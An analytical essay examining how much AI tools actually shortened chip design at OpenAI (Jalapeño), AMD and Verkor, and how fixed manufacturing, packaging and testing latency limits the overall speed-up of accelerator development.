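OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-known accelerator that engineers designed quickly with AI help. When OpenAI (2026) announced the nine-month schedule in June, it said it believed no advanced high-performance chip of this kind had taken less time. This looks like a gain in speed, but Jalapeño's designers also used AI to put more into the chip, and several things besides AI helped them finish early. In November, OpenAI described work on AMD's processors that looks more like absorption, in which its models improved circuits that AMD had already optimized.

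### When did the nine months start?

The June announcement counts the nine months from "initial design", which is ambiguous. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that the companies had given few details. OpenAI's engineers were more specific in August at Hot Chips, a yearly processor conference. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months ran from the first RTL to tape-out. The engineers' timeline also included an architecture concept in late 2024, so some design work came before the nine months began.

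Shan and colleagues start even earlier, when OpenAI hired the first members of the team in mid-2024, and get about 16 months. They date the tape-out to November 2025, which gives three clocks for the same project:

| Start of the clock | Approximate date | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | 12 months |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 months |

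The February date comes from counting back nine months. It fits OpenAI's statement that its engineers began using o3-mini, an early reasoning model, on the design in early 2025. The 12-month figure could be off by a month or two either way because "late 2024" is vague.

Lorica (2026) interviews Ho in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* and mentions hearing figures of 16, 19 and nine months. In his notes on the episode, he writes that AI helped compress "parts of" the development cycle to nine months, which is probably the most accurate short description.

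Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as saying that the team started work "back in November 2025", but Shan and colleagues place the tape-out in that same month. A nine-month project that began then would also have ended in August 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that it had working chips in its laboratory. Ho may have meant November 2024, which would match the date of the architecture concept.

How much time OpenAI appears to have saved depends on where the count starts. Ho doesn't say where his old norm of 18 months to two years begins. If it begins at the first RTL, Jalapeño took half the usual time or less. If it begins at the concept, Jalapeño took between half and two-thirds. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a norm of two to three years from concept to tape-out, but compares it with the nine months. The fair comparison is with the 12 months from concept,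 which is still only a third to a half of the norm. On most of these comparisons Jalapeño was fast, but by less than the nine-month figure suggests.

### An ambitious chip with some familiar parts

Jalapeño was ambitious in most respects, though a team can finish sooner by designing something modest. Its main die is as large as the reticle limit allows, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. It uses HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, which few accelerators had adopted before. Google's and Amazon's chips, from much older programs, were still using the previous generation. The designers of Google's first TPU had given up a faster memory interface to save time, while OpenAI's team used the newest one on a shorter schedule.

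The processor cores are also more complicated than they had to be. Most accelerators rely on software to move data into place before it is needed. Jalapeño's cores have caches and can run instructions out of order, which helps them keep working on small tasks where other chips spend much of their time waiting. But Shan and colleagues describe a simplified memory system, in which each group of cores sits next to its own share of the memory, an arrangement engineers could repeat across the die.

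Besides 3D stacking, the team left out co-packaged optics, which put the light-based links between chips inside the processor's package. Ho called these decisions "pragmatic trade-offs". According to Converge Digest, he thinks co-packaged optics could offer the best density and energy efficiency but would be difficult to operate in a data center. OpenAI might therefore have left them out even with a longer schedule, so one can't attribute everything the team gave up to the push for speed.

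OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open AI models. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison. Even so, Jalapeño is clearly not a weak chip that OpenAI rushed out to meet a deadline.

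The second stepping improved performance per watt by 25%, which Tom's Hardware considers large enough to suggest oversights in the first. With a longer schedule, the team might have found some of these improvements before tape-out, but it might have needed real chips to find them.

### How AI changed the design work

OpenAI says its models helped the team explore different implementations and shortened the loops of design, measurement and verification. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, the team ran simulated AI workloads on a draft design, looked at the resulting speed, power and area, changed the RTL, and repeated the process. The team settled the specification gradually, along with the design, rather than completing it first.

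This method works only if changes take little work. In an ordinary project, a late change to the RTL can force engineers to redo verification and layout, so managers try to settle the architecture early. OpenAI's team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL. If AI made each change quicker, the team could have frozen the RTL sooner and taped out before November. It seems to have used at least some of the time saved to keep improving the design.

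The models also made individual circuits smaller. One new multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that such changes had reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and, according to Shan and colleagues, the area of the vector units by 8%. OpenAI later estimated the reduction for the vector units at about 13%. The two vector-unit figures may differ because the later one counts only standard cells or because OpenAI revised its estimate.

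These savings apply only to parts of the chip. Suppose the matrix units would have filled 40% of the die and the vector units 15%. Savings of 10% and 13% would then free about 6% of the die, enough for roughly 12% more of both kinds of unit. The team would still need enough power and memory bandwidth to keep the extra units busy.

OpenAI says the smaller circuits let the team "fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule", which is a clear case of absorption. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that OpenAI's president said human designers would have needed weeks to find some of these savings. AI saved those weeks only if the team would otherwise have spent them finding the savings by hand. OpenAI's wording suggests that, at least for the arithmetic circuits, the team would instead have taped out with the larger versions, in which case AI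 improved the chip but saved no time.

AI did not replace the standard design tools. Ho told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI used the usual EDA software for the final checks on timing and signal quality, because the results have to be right and there is no real alternative yet.

### Other reasons the project was short

OpenAI probably also benefited from hiring more engineers and from having less to design.

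Broadcom did much of the work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, which turns a logic design into something a foundry can make. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* argues that no new chip tapes out in nine months unless a manufacturing platform is already in place. Broadcom had spent a decade developing its packaging methods, partly on Google's TPUs.

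Ho says that OpenAI started from scratch, without a line of existing code. That may be true of OpenAI's part, but probably not of the whole product. Jalapeño's high-speed links to other chips sit on a separate small die made on a slightly different process. Circuits like these are a Broadcom specialty, so Broadcom may well have adapted existing designs. OpenAI has not said how much of the chip was reused, which makes any productivity gain hard to calculate.

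*Openai in house chip development*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, relays a Reuters report from early 2025 that OpenAI's chip team had also grown, recently doubling from 20 people to 40. This happened at about the time the nine months began, so it could explain some of the speed, although new hires need time to learn the project and the count leaves out everyone at Broadcom.

Experience may have mattered as much as numbers. Ho spent almost nine years at Google, where he helped lead the TPU program and co-wrote the 2021 work on floorplanning with machine learning. In *OpenAI首顆自研晶片登場 不靠輝達只花9個月…關鍵是他*, a Taiwanese magazine article carried by 聯合新聞網, a person in the chip industry said this experience saved OpenAI much of the trial and error that beginners go through. According to the article, OpenAI also knew exactly which AI models the chip would run, so its architects had less to guess.

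Shan and colleagues find the short schedule unsurprising, citing money, practical design choices and a very strong team. They also think the schedule supports the claim that AI speeds up chip design. These explanations are compatible. For example, money can buy more simulation and emulation, which gives the AI systems faster feedback on their changes.

Without language models, Google's team took the first TPU from design to deployment in 15 months, so design alone must have taken about a year or less. The TPU was a far simpler chip than Jalapeño and used an older process, and a team today would find Jalapeño much harder to design without AI. Still, a good team with a narrow task could beat Ho's old norm a decade before AI agents could write RTL.

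The AI systems were also much weaker for most of the project than they are now. OpenAI started with o3-mini, and Ho says the models improved enormously before tape-out. So AI may explain less of the nine months than OpenAI's announcement implies, and the next project could gain more from it. Ho expects AI to speed up future chip projects, but he won't promise nine months.

He also doesn't expect to run such projects one after another. Besides objecting to replacing a fleet for a 2% gain, he says new memory and manufacturing technology won't be ready in time. OpenAI's second chip is consistent with this. In late August 2026, more than nine months after the first tape-out, OpenAI called the second chip "deep in development", and Tom's Hardware reports that it is approaching tape-out. ServeTheHome says the chip is meant to improve performance per watt. OpenAI seems willing to wait longer between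 chips for a bigger improvement, which is closer to the industry's usual behavior than the first nine months were.

### "A year of progress" at AMD

In November 2026, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) in AMD's upcoming flagship GPU design, and single-digit gains in key blocks of AMD's next flagship processor. OpenAI's model rewrote the RTL of circuits that calculate, control operations or move data. It then used Synopsys tools to check that each rewritten block behaved like the original and to compare the effects on PPA. AMD has already put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture, and has saved others for future versions.

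The 14% is the best result, not an average. PPA combines power, performance and area, and OpenAI doesn't say how it weighted them. A block that is 14% smaller at the same speed and power would be useful in a different way from one that uses 14% less power.

OpenAI describes the work as "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months. In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Tom's Hardware took this to mean that a year of ordinary design work was done in under five months. OpenAI is describing how quickly the circuits improved, and does not say that AMD finished its chip seven months early.

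Suppose AMD's engineers normally improve a GPU's circuits by 14% a year, or about 6% in five months. If they got 14% in those five months with the AI model, the circuits improved 2.4 times as fast as usual, but AMD could still have taped out on the day it had planned. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*, Brockman called the gain "roughly an additional year of progress". "Additional" suggests that the gain came on top of what AMD would have achieved by the same date.

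AMD's project looks like a typical case of absorption, though AMD could in principle have used the gain for speed. If it had set aside a year to reach a 14% improvement, it could have stopped after five months and taped out early. OpenAI gives neither the planned nor the actual tape-out date, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether AMD saved any time. OpenAI also measured the improvement against "heavily optimized baselines", circuits that AMD's engineers had already worked on at length.

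The contrast with Jalapeño fits the model of Cohen and colleagues, in which a company with a good product on sale has less reason to hurry than a newcomer. AMD already sells accelerators, and its customers expect new ones at certain times. OpenAI had no chip of its own, so any delay meant relying entirely on other companies' hardware for longer. The contrast could also have a simpler explanation. The AI model worked on existing circuits, and by that stage AMD may have fixed its launch plans, so refining the chip might have been the only use for the gain.

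OpenAI's own chip design tests also measure performance. It gave several models two small open-source processor cores and asked them to increase the number of instructions each core could run per second. Each run limited how much text the model could read and write. A design got no points if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the original area, and otherwise its score depended on its speed. Models got no extra credit for finishing early. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs, and its newest model had the highest average score on both cores.

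All five models did better when they designed a core from written requirements than when they improved the existing code. OpenAI notes that a fresh design could leave out features the tests didn't need, such as performance counters, and says that requiring these features and tightening the area limit would make the test more like real chip design. Part of the models' success may therefore come from omitting features, the kind of shortcut a human team takes when short of time.

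OpenAI now plans to turn this work into a product. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reports that the two companies are developing a model that can run Synopsys's design tools. They say it will let engineers consider more options and deliver more sophisticated chips. Both would absorb the gain instead of shortening the project. A customer in a race could still use the product to finish sooner, but the companies apparently don't expect that to be its main appeal.

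### Twelve hours and eighty hours

The shortest design times come from Verkor's Design Conductor agent. In its first demonstration, Krishna and colleagues gave the agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, along with a simulator of the processor's instructions, the instruction manuals and some software tools. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, found and fixed its own bugs, and produced a finished layout in 12 hours without further human help.

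Nobody manufactured the processor. The agent designed it for ASAP7, an imitation 7-nanometre process that researchers use for experiments but no foundry runs. The layout was a square 0.07 millimetres on each side, not counting the caches. The processor reached 1.48 GHz in the tools' timing analysis, a little short of the requested 1.6 GHz.

The agent's run ended after 12 hours because Krishna and colleagues stopped it once it had used a certain amount of text. It could have gone on improving the design indefinitely. The agent spent part of the 12 hours taking several versions of the processor to a layout and comparing them, which a human team would rarely do because each version would take too long. So even in this very fast project, some of the gain went into a better design.

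The short instructions also took skill to write. Without their limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also made beginner's mistakes, such as assuming that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide systems like this one.

Five months after the first demonstration, the same team tried a design much closer to an AI accelerator. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked a new version of the agent for a chip that compresses a language model's working memory and does some of the calculations on it. They gave the agent a few hundred words of instructions, the research papers on the compression method and an existing software version. The agent took about 80 hours to choose an architecture, write and verify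 the RTL, and fit the result onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

Again, Verkor did not report making the chip. It estimates that the design would take up 5.7 mm² on a 16-nanometre process, about 1/150 the area of a die at the reticle limit. Verkor also didn't have enough simulation servers to test the complete language model on more than 64 tokens of text at a time, while real users often give a model thousands. A company about to spend $30 million on masks would want much more evidence.

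Checking and correcting the design took more of the agent's effort than anything else, as it would for a human team. But the main bottleneck, according to Krishna and colleagues, was human review. If an agent finishes a design in three days and engineers need six weeks to confirm that it is right, making the agent twice as fast saves a day and a half. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues have so far is for designers to think carefully about the power, performance and area targets before the agent starts.

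These experiments suggest that AI could shorten some design stages by far more than the historical 20% a year. They are weaker support for the forecast of complex chips in three to six months, since nobody has used the agent to tape out a complex chip. In the same forecast, teams also use the agent to "push for more aggressive cost and performance targets", which would absorb some of the gain.

### More frequent chips are not always faster chips

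Several companies have promised new AI chips more often. As with Apple's phone processors, this need not mean faster design, because projects can overlap. If they start at regular intervals,

time between releases = development time / number of projects under way

A company that takes three years to develop a chip can release one every year with three teams. To release one every six months, it could halve its development time or hire three more teams. Hiring more teams would not help a developer that wants hardware designed for the latest AI models, because each chip's architects would still have had to guess three years before its release what those models would need.

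Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that the company would move to a yearly release schedule, and it has roughly kept to it. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in late 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, and Rubin in August 2026. But Blackwell Ultra was an upgrade to Blackwell, not a new architecture. The gap between new architectures fell from a little over two years before Blackwell to about 20 months after it. Part of that reduction is misleading, because a design flaw delayed Blackwell, which lengthened the first gap and shortened the second. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, but that date doesn't show when design began.

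Meta announced in March 2026 that it would release four generations of its own accelerator within two years, or about one every six months. Its plan relies on modular parts, and several of the chips can use the same racks and network. Modular design is a sensible way to shorten a project, but Meta could also release a chip every six months by overlapping longer projects. Shan and colleagues wrote in August that Meta's chip program had not got off the ground, despite having started much earlier than OpenAI's.

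Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla was aiming for a nine-month design cycle for the chips after AI5, its next processor for cars and robots. He did not define the cycle, so it may not be comparable with OpenAI's nine months. Tesla also has a poor record of meeting its dates. In 2024 Musk expected AI5 in the second half of 2025, but by November 2025 he did not expect large volumes until mid-2027.

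OpenAI's plans show the difference between design time and the time between releases. HotHardware says the company's next chip is reportedly due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. If so, the team that designed a chip in nine months will release its first two chips more than a year apart.

The table lists what each company or team appears to have done with its gain:

| Case | What went to speed | What went to the design | Who says so | What nobody has reported |
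|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 9 months from first RTL to tape-out, against a norm of 18–24 | Smaller arithmetic units, more computing on the die, changes until the RTL freeze | OpenAI and Ho | How long the team would have taken without AI, and how much it reused |
| AMD's GPU and processor | No saving reported | Up to 14% better PPA on the GPU, single digits on the processor | OpenAI, with public praise from AMD's chief executive | Planned and actual tape-out dates |
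| First Design Conductor processor | Requirements to layout in 12 hours | Several complete versions to compare | Krishna and colleagues | A working chip, or a human team's time on the same task |
| Design Conductor 2.0 accelerator | Concept to FPGA layout in 80 hours | Custom arithmetic circuits | Krishna and colleagues | A working chip, or tests on long texts |
| Nvidia | A new product about once a year | A new architecture or an upgrade each time | Nvidia | Development time per chip |
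| Meta and Tesla | Targets of 6 months between chips and 9 months per design | Not clear | The companies | A series of chips delivered on those schedules |

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, design tools or chips, and they choose which projects to publicize. A team that tried the same tools and still finished late would have little reason to give a talk about it. OpenAI's second chip could be more informative than its first because it can be compared with an earlier project. For that comparison to be useful, OpenAI would have to publish the date of the first RTL, the tape-out date it planned at that point, and any features it later added or dropped.

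## The steps after design that better tools do not shorten

OpenAI designed Jalapeño in nine months and then expected to wait about 13 more before using it. Faster design doesn't shorten this wait, though a developer in a race can shorten parts of it in other ways. Some of the wait is physically unavoidable, and the rest comes from queuing behind other customers' chips or from the developer's own caution.

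### Masks and wafers

The first job after tape-out is to make the masks. Wang (2026) notes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have sped up some of the calculations that correct the mask patterns by a factor of 40 to 60. Drawing the patterns is harder to speed up, because an electron beam needs many hours for each of the most detailed masks, and technicians then have to inspect and repair it. Foundries rarely publish how long a full set takes, but a few weeks is a reasonable guess for an advanced chip. Not all of that time delays the project, because the foundry can start on the lowest layers before the masks for the upper ones are ready.

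Wafer fabrication is the longest manufacturing step. It takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 figures Wang cites from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chipmakers. The figures are five years old, but Jalapeño's schedule fits them.

Part of this time is a physical limit. The factory has to build each layer on top of the last, so extra machines don't make any single wafer go faster. But wafers also spend much of their time waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue,

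average wait = processing time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80%, a wafer waits four times as long as its processing takes, and at 90% it waits nine times as long. Real factories do better than this, because they schedule arrivals and the model assumes that wafers turn up at random. Still, a foundry with machines that cost over $200 million each wants to keep them busy, and that makes queues longer.

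A developer in a hurry can pay for a priority lot, a batch of wafers that goes to the front of every queue. This can save weeks, but only if few customers do it, since each priority lot delays all the other lots. In an AI race, several developers would probably want priority at the same foundry at once.

A priority lot is also small. A standard lot has 25 wafers, and each wafer has room for about 60 dies at the reticle limit, so one lot yields at most 1,500 accelerators. At Jalapeño's rated 700 watts each, they would draw about one megawatt in total. One lot gives engineers plenty of chips to test, but it adds very little to a large developer's computing.

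AI could also make factories more productive. Wang mentions an industry analysis that credits AI with 3–5% higher equipment throughput in some applications. In the queue model, a machine that was busy 90% of the time and became 5% faster would have a queue about a third shorter. But a foundry with unmet demand would probably use the gain to accept more wafers until the machine was as busy as before, so customers would get more chips without getting them sooner.

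A developer could also use an older manufacturing process, which has fewer layers to print. By the 2021 figures, a process with the average fabrication time would save two to eight weeks. *Defying Moore*, an article on specialized chips made with older processes, estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times for a die of the same size. If a chip's value falls with progress at the frontier, a 2.9-fold gain is worth a wait of about 12 weeks even if the frontier advances 100-fold a year. Fabrication time alone is therefore a poor reason to choose the older process, though a developer might also save time in physical design or avoid a queue.

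### Packaging and bring-up

Jalapeño gives a rough idea of how long packaging takes. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had spent only three months testing real chips, so the first chips must have arrived around late May, about 26 weeks after tape-out. If fabrication took 14 to 20 weeks, that leaves 6 to 12 weeks for masks, packaging, initial tests and shipping.

For large orders, the wait for manufacturing capacity may matter more than the time manufacturing takes. Futurum Group calls TSMC's advanced packaging the industry's chokepoint and suggests that it could limit deployment more than design ever did. According to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*, Broadcom has secured the wafers, memory and substrates (the small boards that carry the packages) for its 2027 and 2028 sales targets, and it plans to open its own substrate plant in Singapore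 to ease a shortage. Booking this far ahead shortens the wait for a chip whose design is finished on schedule, but a design finished early must still wait for its slot unless another customer agrees to swap.

Bring-up is the part of the fixed latency that AI can shorten most. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) reported that by 24 June, about a month after the first chips arrived, samples were running AI models at the clock rate and power planned for production. Much of the remaining work was software. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks, and the team went from running a model on eight chips to running it on 32 in eight days. OpenAI says its models helped engineers get three AI models that had not been in the production plan working well within two months.

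Engineers can do some of this before the chip exists. An emulator typically runs at around a thousandth of the chip's speed, so it needs about a quarter of an hour to imitate one second of the chip's operation. That is fast enough to start up drivers and find many faults. To predict performance, OpenAI used a simulator whose results were within 5% of what the real hardware later achieved. Neither method can show how the finished package handles heat, or how much one chip differs from the next.

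### Tests a developer might skip

Wang separates three kinds of testing that people often confuse. Bring-up shows whether the design works, production tests show whether each chip has a defect, and reliability tests show whether the chips will last. A faster way of doing one provides no evidence about the others.

Reliability tests have a minimum length because wear takes time. The usual industry standard asks for 1,000 hours of operation at high temperature, which is about six weeks, on samples from three production lots. Heat makes the chips age faster, by a factor that engineers commonly estimate as

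exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier of the process that causes the wear. With a common assumption of 0.7 electronvolts for E, a test at 125°C ages a chip about 78 times as fast as use at 55°C, so 1,000 hours stand for almost nine years. For an accelerator that runs at 85°C, the factor is only about ten, and the same test stands for a little over a year. Engineers can't simply turn up the heat to finish sooner, because the chips would begin to fail in ways they never would in normal use.

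Companies can choose how much of this evidence to wait for, depending on how much risk they will accept. A company that sells chips has reason to wait because it must honor warranties. An AI developer that uses its own chips and expects to replace them in two years could install them while the tests are still running, and keep spares for those that fail early. Chips that keep running but produce wrong results would be a bigger concern for the developer, since they could spoil a long training run before anyone noticed.

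Production tests offer smaller savings. Wang describes a study of products at the chipmaker NXP that each go through 41 to 164 tests. The researchers proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some products. Testing time wouldn't necessarily fall by the same percentage, because some tests take much longer than others. And a test that chips almost never fail may be the only one that catches a rare defect.

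Ordering production wafers before engineers have finished validating the design saves the most time. Suppose the wafers cost $100 million and there is a one-in-three chance that a fault will make them useless. The developer then accepts an expected loss of $33 million to get its first large batch about four months earlier, which would be cheap for a company in a close race. It can limit the loss by holding back the memory and packaging until the design has passed, and by stopping some wafers before the factory adds the wiring, so that they can still be finished with revised wiring if that fixes the fault.

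| Step | Rough time | What sets it | What a hurried developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | A few weeks | Drawing and inspecting each plate | Start the lower layers before the set is complete |
| Wafer fabrication | 14–20 weeks on advanced processes | Layers in sequence, plus queues | Pay for priority, or use an older process |
| Advanced packaging | Several weeks | Assembly, plus queues for substrates, memory and packaging lines | Reserve capacity early |
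| Bring-up | Three months or more | Faults and unfinished software | Use emulators first, and AI to write software |
| Reliability tests | Six weeks or more | Wear, and how much proof the developer wants | Deploy before the tests end |
| Volume ramp | About a year for Jalapeño | Supplies, yield, and places to put the chips | Order production wafers before validation ends |

The steps overlap, so the times don't simply add up.

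### Jalapeño after tape-out

The announcement by OpenAI and Broadcom described Jalapeño as "developed from design to production in nine months", but at the end of the nine months OpenAI had only a finished design. The rest of the schedule looks like this:

| Date | Event | Months after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| Late May 2026 | First chips running | 6 |
| Late August 2026 | Second stepping in the factory, qualification under way | 9 |
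| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 13 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the output | 25 |

OpenAI had apparently not announced a first deployment of its Jalapeño chips by early December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* carries a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of them in a data center leased from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank. SB Energy was still negotiating the loans to build it. In Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), one of the people familiar with the talks says the chips will not ship in volume until the end of 2027, which matches the schedule Shan and colleagues gave in August.

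OpenAI could still meet its 2026 target with a few racks, which would be useful for finding problems but would not provide much computing. A 300-megawatt site could power at most about 430,000 chips at their rated 700 watts each, and fewer in practice because cooling and networking also use power. Making 430,000 dies would take more than 7,000 wafers, or almost 300 standard lots, even if no die had a defect.

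The second stepping probably affects the schedule too. If its wafers entered the factory in mid-August and took 14 to 20 weeks, they would come out between late November and early January, and would then need packaging. So a deployment in December would probably use the first stepping or a small early batch of the second. OpenAI may have decided to hold volume production for the 25% gain in performance per watt. Because the site won't be ready until 2027, waiting for the better version would cause very little delay.

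Buildings may also hold up other customers. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that his company could ship "significantly more" chips. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan's forecast accounted for both scarce supplies and doubts about whether customers could install the chips on time.

Nvidia went through the same steps faster, taking about ten months from Rubin's tape-out to the first shipments, by the dates that Shan and colleagues give. Nvidia had large orders with its suppliers and already had customers waiting, while OpenAI was preparing its first chip and its first rack. The comparison suggests that two or three of Jalapeño's 13 months came from inexperience or choice, and that even a very practiced company needs most of a year.

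Jalapeño's lead over ordinary projects also looks smaller when manufacturing time is included. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as a typical time from RTL to bring-up on advanced processes. Jalapeño took roughly 15 months, nine for design and six for manufacturing, which is only a sixth less. The comparison is rough because the typical project may have been a much simpler chip.

### How much faster could the whole project get?

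The project takes 22 months, with nine for design and 13 more to first deployment. If AI made design instantaneous, the project would still take 13 months, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Tripling the speed of design would cut the total to 16 months, making the project about 1.4 times as fast.

The limit depends on where the project starts and ends. Counting from the architecture concept adds about three months of design and raises the limit to 1.9. Counting until most of the chips have shipped adds a year of waiting and lowers it to 1.4. The lower figure is more relevant to time-to-capability because a developer needs the chips in large numbers.

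These are examples of a general rule called Amdahl's law. If a share f of a project gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project gets

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster, and never more than 1/(1 − f) times. Wang applies the same idea to a made-up chip project in which design, verification and physical checks take 70% of the time, manufacturing 20% and testing afterwards 10%. In his middle scenario, writing RTL gets four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but the project as a whole gets only 1.47 times as fast. His optimistic scenario gives a factor of two. He presents these as assumptions about the next three to five years, not as a forecast.

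Design took nine months, only about 40% of Jalapeño's time to first deployment, so OpenAI has less left to gain from faster design than Wang's imaginary company. If design had taken 24 months, the top of Ho's old norm, the same chip would have taken 37 months. Compared with that, OpenAI saved 15 months, and eliminating design time entirely could save only nine more.

The 13 months, which is close to the one-year delay in Davidson's takeoff model, may also fall if AI systems write software, diagnose faults and schedule factories better. But they would have to shorten many small delays, some of them at other companies. A month saved in packaging is worth as much to the developer as a month saved in design, though during a takeoff it might be much harder to achieve.

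### When hurrying causes a re-spin

Fixing a fault found after manufacture can take more time than the developer saved by taping out early. Wang reports that only 14% of the chip projects in Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey succeeded with their first silicon and 75% finished behind schedule, according to the participants themselves.

A simple illustration shows what is at stake. Let D be the design time, L the months needed to manufacture and test each version, and p the chance that a version works. If p is the same for every version, the company needs 1/p versions on average, so

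expected time = D + L/p

If L = 5 months and p = 1/2, the steps after design take ten months on average. If the company skips two months of verification and p falls to 1/3, those steps take 15 months on average, so the chip arrives three months later even with the two months saved. The shortcut would save time only if p stayed above about 42%.

The formula also works in the other direction. If a company used better tools to verify more thoroughly and raised p from 1/2 to 2/3, it would have a working chip 2.5 months sooner on average, without taping out any earlier. Someone who looked only at tape-out dates would mistake this gain for absorption.

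A company that must meet a deadline might still prefer to gamble. Suppose careful design takes ten months and hurried design takes eight:

| Months from the start | Chance of a working chip with careful design | With hurried design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 33% |
| 15 | 50% | 33% |
| 18 | 50% | 56% |
| 20 | 75% | 56% |
| 23 | 75% | 70% |

If the race ends in month 14, only the hurried design has a chance of being finished in time. The careful design is more likely than the hurried one to be finished by month 15, and on average it finishes three months sooner.

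The assumption that every version is equally likely to work is too pessimistic for most chips. With p = 14%, the formula gives seven versions and about three years of manufacturing and testing, which few companies would survive. Engineers learn what is wrong with the first version and usually fix it in the second. They can also use a faulty chip to develop software in the meantime, and a fault with a workaround may not need a re-spin.

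Suppose every version after the first has an 80% chance of working. The expected time after design is then

L + (1 − p) × L/0.8

With L = 5, lowering the first version's chance from 1/2 to 1/3 adds only about one month, so the company that skipped two months of verification now finishes a month ahead. Whether skipping verification saves time therefore depends on the kind of faults it leaves. A few separate faults are tolerable if engineers can find them on the first chips. But a fault that stops the chip from starting may hide several others, and each new version may reveal only the next one.

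Despite the short schedule, Jalapeño's first stepping worked well enough for OpenAI to publish its benchmark results. OpenAI has not said whether the second stepping also fixes faults.

### Fixed latency over several generations

In the earlier example of a single chip that steadily loses value, fixed latency had no effect on the best design time. It matters when a company designs one chip after another and waits for each to be ready before starting the next. One month of design work then brings one month's worth of improvement, but the company still has to wait the full manufacturing time to get it.

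As an illustration, let the improvement in each generation grow as the square root of the design time t, so that each extra month adds less than the last. If generations don't overlap, the average pace of progress is

√t / (t + L)

which is highest when t = L. With a fixed latency of nine months, the paces compare as follows:

| Design time per generation | Time between generations | Pace, compared with the best |
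|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 60% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 87% |
| 9 months | 18 months | 100% |
| 27 months | 36 months | 87% |

Spending one month on each design instead of the optimal nine slows progress by 40%, while a moderately shorter or longer design time slows it only a little. If tools become three times as productive, each generation might improve by √(3t) instead of √t, where t is the design time. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast whatever the design time, so the best design time is still nine months. Even a company that cares only about the speed of progress puts the entire gain into better chips.

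This result depends on the assumption that improvements grow as the square root of design time. If they grew as the cube root, the best design time would be half the fixed latency, but it still wouldn't depend on the tools. Better tools would shorten design if each generation had a performance ceiling, set for example by its memory and manufacturing process. If each month of work closes about 10% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, the best design time is 11 months, and tripling that rate cuts it to under six months.

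But most large chip companies overlap their projects. In August 2026, while the first Jalapeño was still going through qualification, OpenAI said the third generation was already taking shape. If a design team starts its next chip on the day it tapes out the last one, new chips arrive every t months and the fixed latency delays only the first, so in this model it no longer penalizes short designs. The pace becomes √t / t, which keeps rising as designs get shorter. Nine-month designs give twice the best pace possible without overlap, and one-month designs give six times that best pace.

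But the team then has to design chips without knowing whether the earlier ones work. With one-month designs and a nine-month wait, it would tape out nine more chips before it had tested the first. If the first had a fault in a block that all of them shared, the company would have ten faulty chips and, at $30 million per mask set, would lose $300 million. It would also have spent those months improving a design using only simulations. Simulators as accurate as OpenAI's reduce this problem for performance, but not for heat or electrical faults.

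Design work that takes longer can overlap with manufacturing of the previous chip and still benefit from that chip's tests. If the work takes nine months and starts at the previous tape-out, the test results arrive just as the new design is due for tape-out, in time to cancel it but too late to change much. OpenAI left more time. By late August, it had already tested its first chip for three months and had not yet taped out the second, so the engineers could use what they had learned.

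Improvements that miss one tape-out, like some of the changes that OpenAI's model proposed for AMD, also have to wait for another. If tools keep finding such changes, a company will always be tempted to delay the tape-out to include a few more.

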